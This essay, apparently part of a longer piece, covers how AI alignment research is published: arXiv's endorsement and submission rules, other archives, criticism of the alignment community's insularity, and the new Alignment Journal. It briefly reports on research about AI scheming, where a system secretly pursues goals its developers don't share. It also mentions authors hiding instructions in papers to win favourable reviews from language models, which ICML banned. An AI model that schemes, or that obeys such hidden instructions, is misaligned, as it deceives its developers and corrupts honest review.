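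arXiv makes an exception for research on how science and technology affect society. That covers much of what belongs in "Computers and Society", the class Hendrycks recommended for conceptual pieces, and it probably helps a study of AI's effects on, say, employment or elections. An argument that future AI systems might seize power has a weaker claim to it, because the author is reasoning about systems that don't yet exist and may have no data to report.

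Until arXiv changed its endorsement rules on 21 January 2026, a university email address was often enough. Jones (2026) reported that first-time authors now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, while people who have already posted in the same section do not. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. In mathematics, according to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, authors may still get automatic approval if they have an institutional address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. An independent researcher without an institutional address has to find an endorser. JanB's offer to endorse people himself is more useful now than it was in 2022.

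arXiv also suspends authors for a year if they submit unchecked output from a language model. The standard, which its scientific director Steinn Sigurðsson gave to CERN Courier (2026), is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible. After the year is up, some of them may have to get papers through peer review before arXiv will take their work, typically three times.

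Authors may still use AI tools if they report any significant use and take responsibility for the result. These tools can now do much of the work that Manheim found worthless, such as fixing margins and drawing diagrams in code. He did value adding citations, but leaving that to a tool without checking its output can get every author on the paper suspended.

arXiv's latest restriction, in force since 1 October 2026, limits each author to two new submissions per calendar month and three in progress at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions that September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they led to almost 9,000 support requests. Submissions still rose in the limit's first month, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions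 to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

Few alignment researchers write more than two arXiv papers a month, so the cap will seldom stop them directly. It does limit trial and error, because rejected submissions count towards the total, as Avasthi (2026) pointed out in a critical post. If Nanda had made his two attempts in the same month, they would have used up his allowance. Several commenters wanted one person to convert and submit the forum's best posts for everyone, but the cap would let that person submit only a few. One person could still do the conversions if each author handled the submission and the endorsement.

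Avasthi complained more broadly that arXiv is matching the pace of science to the time its volunteers have. That shortage of time also affects borderline papers, because a moderator with twice as many submissions to review has less reason to puzzle over an unusual one, and forum posts tend to look unusual.

### Other archives and citable forum posts

When arXiv turned down Byrnes's series, he put it on the Open Science Framework (OSF), where researchers share papers and data, and was content with that. OSF also hosts SocArXiv, a social science archive. Under its *Moderation Policy*, SocArXiv takes papers at any stage of publication and does not treat acceptance as a judgement of quality. Its volunteers still check papers before they appear, and they ban people who waste their time with AI-written submissions that lack original content. A commenter on JanB's post recommended PhilPapers, a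 philosophy archive and index, saying its moderation is milder than arXiv's. Its subject area would also suit many conceptual posts.

Universities run archives too. After the October 2025 change, the Stanford Digital Repository invited Stanford authors to deposit their position papers and reviews there and get a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes a document easy to cite. Independent researchers, who have the most trouble with arXiv, are also the least likely to have access to such a service. ML researchers also don't check any of these archives for new work the way they check arXiv, so a paper there gets a stable reference and perhaps shows up in search results, but few people come across it by chance.

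The remaining option is to leave the post where it is and make it easier to cite. A LessWrong user proposed this in January 2023, pointing to MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians that provides a ready-made citation for each page. A commenter replied that the LessWrong team could easily add this feature, but that it would do much less good unless Google Scholar also indexed the posts and counted citations to them, which the commenter had no idea how to arrange.

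The writer Gwern had already got Google Scholar to index pages from a personal website, gwern.net. Gwern added a few hidden labels to each page's code, giving the title, author, date and address in a form that Google Scholar can read. Gwern had copied the labels from another researcher's site and wasn't sure which were necessary. Google Scholar sometimes treats citations of one page as citations of different works, and Gwern merges those by hand.

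If the same labels worked for LessWrong, the forum's developers could give every post the searchability on JanB's list at once, without endorsement, LaTeX or moderators. The research consultant who excluded anything missing from Google Scholar would then at least have come across the posts. Authors would still need arXiv to reach its newsletters, and an ML researcher choosing what to cite might still prefer a paper.

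## Whether publishing within one community harms the research

If Google Scholar indexed forum posts, outsiders could find them more easily, but their authors might still mostly read, cite and answer one another. Critics call this insularity and say it makes the research worse. They have good evidence that the community is close-knit, but much less evidence that this has harmed its research.

### A separate system of training, funding and publishing

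Transformer made the charge in its 2025 article on AI safety, the field of preventing harm from advanced AI, which includes alignment. According to the magazine, researchers who found universities too slow and too short of computing power built their own system. Newcomers learn the work on programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with mentors. A small circle of donors close to effective altruism pays for much of the training and research. The best known, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also Transformer's main funder. It had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI.

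People in this system tend to know each other. Many live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and their friends and partners often work in the same offices or at the big AI companies. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told the magazine that it was much easier to take on someone familiar than a stranger from the internet. Joining the Alignment Forum also requires earning the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough.

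Transformer's interviewees generally thought people handled these ties in good faith. The magazine still argued that ideas were getting too little scrutiny, that research was concentrating on a few topics when it should have been diversifying, and that the field had given up some of the trust that peer review and formal training earn for scientists. As evidence of that trust, it cited a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest. But the survey measured confidence in scientists generally, so it doesn't show that people trust a result less because it appeared on a forum.

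Researchers who studied the community's culture call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They looked at how members sustain it through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. In their account, a student might come across the ideas in a reading group, follow them up on a forum, and then take a job building language models while still reading the forum's papers. Members now work across companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas spread far beyond the forums.

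That account suggests the community is not entirely isolated, because it spreads its ideas to outsiders quite successfully. The worry is that it may get too little informed criticism from them in return. The way an idea spreads also doesn't settle whether it is right. When someone shared the study's abstract on LessWrong, a reader complained that it was hard to read and never stated its main point. Some ML researchers make roughly the same complaint about forum posts.

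### Rediscovered methods and misread behaviour

Transformer's first example of damage is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks work by examining their internal parts. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, complained that newcomers to the topic "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the topic's popularity, saying that students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and there is free pizza.

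Their joke was partly about fellow academics, some of whom had taken up mechanistic interpretability because so many students wanted advisers. So the two groups were already mixing, which should make rediscovery less common. Authors can also miss earlier work from their own community, as Manheim did with his paper on dynamic safety envelopes. Review prevents this only if the reviewer knows the relevant literature. That is a reason to seek language processing researchers as reviewers for interpretability papers, whether or not the papers go to language processing conferences.

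Dan Hendrycks had a different complaint about mechanistic interpretability, calling the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blaming the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grant-makers. If he was right, a few people's opinions had steered a large part of the field. But in the week the article appeared, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its own work in the area. So at least one large group could change direction, though a company that pays for its own research can do so more easily than a non-profit that depends on grants.

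The second example concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers don't share. In a 2025 paper, researchers compared studies of scheming with the ape-language research of 50 years earlier, when scientists read too much into the signs that trained apes made. They noted that a small, overlapping group had written most of the papers reporting scheming. That group belonged to a close community that expected human-level AI soon, and people worried about rogue AI may be inclined to see it in ambiguous behaviour. Sigal Samuel, who covered the paper for Vox, stressed that the researchers wanted more rigour because they took the risks seriously.

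A shared motive is a reason to check the experiments carefully, but it doesn't show that any particular result is wrong. A company selling a model may have the opposite bias, since it has reasons to interpret the model's behaviour charitably. The comparison with ape-language research is also an awkward argument for academic publishing, because those researchers were university scientists who published in journals, and peer review did not stop them from over-reading their evidence. The comparison does support stricter experiments and critics with different expectations, but publishing elsewhere would provide only some of that.

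### How separate the researchers are

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measure a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. They use "safety" to mean work on keeping powerful systems under control, and "ethics" to mean work on present harms such as biased decisions.

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. They scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list. On this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and 609 mixed.

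Next, Roytburg and Miller linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set. In this network of 4,564 people, 83.1% of the links joined authors on the same side. Just 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two sides. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of same-side links rose to 90.7%. Neither shuffling the labels nor rewiring the links at random produced a split as strong as the real one.

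These figures may make the groups look more separate than they are. Just over half of the authors in the network used terms from both lists across their papers. Random shuffling is also a weak comparison, because researchers in any two specialisms, such as translation and robotics, would probably work with others in their own field much more often than chance predicts.

The study also can't settle the dispute between Krueger and his critics, because it doesn't compare forums with ML venues. Roytburg and Miller drew only on conference proceedings and excluded arXiv preprints, so a researcher who publishes solely on LessWrong does not appear in the network. The 2,874 safety papers show that plenty of safety research reaches conferences, but the count includes topics such as robustness, which many ML researchers study without any connection to the forums.

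Other signs suggest that the boundary has weakened. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe", whereas Saphra said safety was now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS had grown about twentyfold in three years. AAAI, a large general conference on AI, gave alignment papers their own submission timetable for its 2026 meeting. None of this measures how many forum authors also publish at conferences, which would be the most useful number for judging whether the two groups still work separately.

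### Speed and the faults of conference review

The Alignment Forum's founders said that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but they thought an online forum could provide "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" (quoted in the EA Forum's entry on the Alignment Forum; Pablo, 2022).

They were right that conference publishing is slow. Alignment papers for AAAI's 2026 meeting were due by 1 August 2025, with final decisions scheduled for 8 November, 14 weeks later. Adam Gleave of FAR told Transformer that by the time a conference accepts a major ML paper, people have usually already seen it on Twitter.

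Conference review has also become a less reliable source of careful criticism. Reviewing is unpaid and difficult, and some overworked academics hand it to ChatGPT. ICML has condemned the practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from language models. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI openly added one AI-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. Respondents to its survey rated those reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weaker at judging whether a paper was new or important, and only 13.8% of respondents said one had changed their evaluation.

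The way conferences assign reviewers adds to the problem. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which used to review papers like a conference, announced in October that it would take submissions all year. It had been assigning all its reviewers at the same time, so availability could matter more than expertise. Alignment papers on unusual subjects are especially likely to suffer from this, because few reviewers in a general ML pool will know the earlier work.

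Persuading authors to use arXiv or conferences does not help when an AI company holds back their research before any reviewer sees it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, and the employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than discussion of its downsides.

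### The Alignment Journal

The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed publication, take a position between Krueger's and Byrnes's. They agree with Krueger that alignment research needs formal review that outsiders can recognise. Like Byrnes, they think ML conferences reward the wrong things, and their own objection is that conferences favour short-term performance gains at the expense of understanding. They also find traditional journals slow and unfamiliar with the alignment literature, while workshops select papers loosely and don't give authors a formal publication. Preprints and forum posts come out at once, but the founders think only the most popular get close attention from experts, who receive no academic credit for it.

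The founders therefore decided to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, plus $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. An adequate review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn $600. The founders considered roughly $3,000 a paper reasonable because they estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

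One reviewer also writes a summary to be published beside the paper. It explains the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and who would benefit from reading it. Authors who cannot agree on its wording with the reviewers and editors can withdraw the paper. *An Alignment Journal*, the post that set out the plans, proposed keeping reviewers anonymous while they discuss a paper and publishing their names by default if the journal accepts it.

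The founders tested paying reviewers and having them write summaries on papers from ODYSSEY, an alignment conference in Berkeley in August 2025. The papers were for the second issue of a conference journal that, according to *Proceedings of ILIAD*, was meant to bridge the gap between the Alignment Forum and academia. Reviewers were to get $200 for a useful review or $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 for writing the summary, for a total of about $850 per paper. They sent their first reports promptly but responded more slowly after the conference. The summaries caused very little conflict with authors.

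When the founders described the trial, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme. The trial is therefore better evidence about the summaries than about whether paying reviewers improves reviewing. One reviewer called a result by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson on random neural networks "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though still useful. If researchers are prone to rediscovering old methods, readers need to know this, and an acceptance alone would not have told them.

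#### What the journal will publish

The journal is for work on the scientific foundations of understanding and steering AI. A paper's main claim should still matter if one deletes any particular model, dataset or benchmark from it. Theorems qualify, as do conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". Editors will normally reject benchmark papers, surveys without deep synthesis, and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. For now they are also unlikely to review work on the ethics, governance or social effects of AI. The journal could therefore suit some of the theory that Kirchner and colleagues found mainly on the forum, but it will do little to close the gap between safety and ethics.

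The journal requires authors to first post their paper on arXiv or one of four other archives, including PhilPapers. This could have kept position papers out of both arXiv and the journal, since arXiv now requires proof of peer review before it considers them. The journal therefore makes an exception for types of paper that the appropriate archive doesn't permit. If it accepts such a paper, the author can show arXiv the peer-reviewed version, although it isn't yet clear how arXiv's moderators will treat reviews from such a new journal.

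The Alignment Journal at first took submissions by invitation. It opened to everyone in October 2026, as planned, and MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced the opening in the journal on 22 October. At that time, its homepage listed eight senior editors and seven advisers. The editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe of University College London, and Vanessa Kosoy, from the independent alignment community. Four papers were under review, including one presenting a mathematical model of what happens when an AI system optimises an imperfect version of human values.

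#### Objections to the journal

One commenter on the first announcement argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy. An organiser replied that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new technical journal. The scope the journal later published includes moral philosophy, but the demand for precision probably still excludes the exploratory writing the commenter had in mind, which would remain on the forums.

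Another commenter thought the journal's announcement would put off general academics, because it used LessWrong phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" and assumed some of that community's views. This mattered because the journal was meant to reach people outside the community. The organisers said that they had not been aiming at LessWrong readers in particular and that this was just how they talked. They promised more conventional wording.

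One reader wanted a filter against low-quality AI-written papers. Riedel, one of the managing editors, replied that editors expected to reject such papers by hand at first and might need automated tools later. Someone else asked what would happen if AI companies offered funding to make their preferred research more prestigious. An organiser thought the risk of bias from company money outweighed its benefit, but was willing to consider personal donations from employees. The founders also worried that paying reviewers might look to academics like another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money.

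In an earlier discussion, a LessWrong user opposed a separate journal because it would divide readers' attention. The user wanted the forums to link to all relevant research so that safety researchers would not have to follow many sources. The journal is compatible with that arrangement, since its authors must post preprints and can link to them from the forum.

The journal could still reproduce the insularity it is meant to reduce. Its first year of funding comes from an AI safety fund, and it judges a paper's value partly by whether some alignment researchers should read it before anything else. Much will depend on whether its editors can recruit reviewers from other fields. To help, they list submissions publicly and let any researcher volunteer to review one. When the journal opened to everyone, its four listed papers had three of the nine reviewers they needed.
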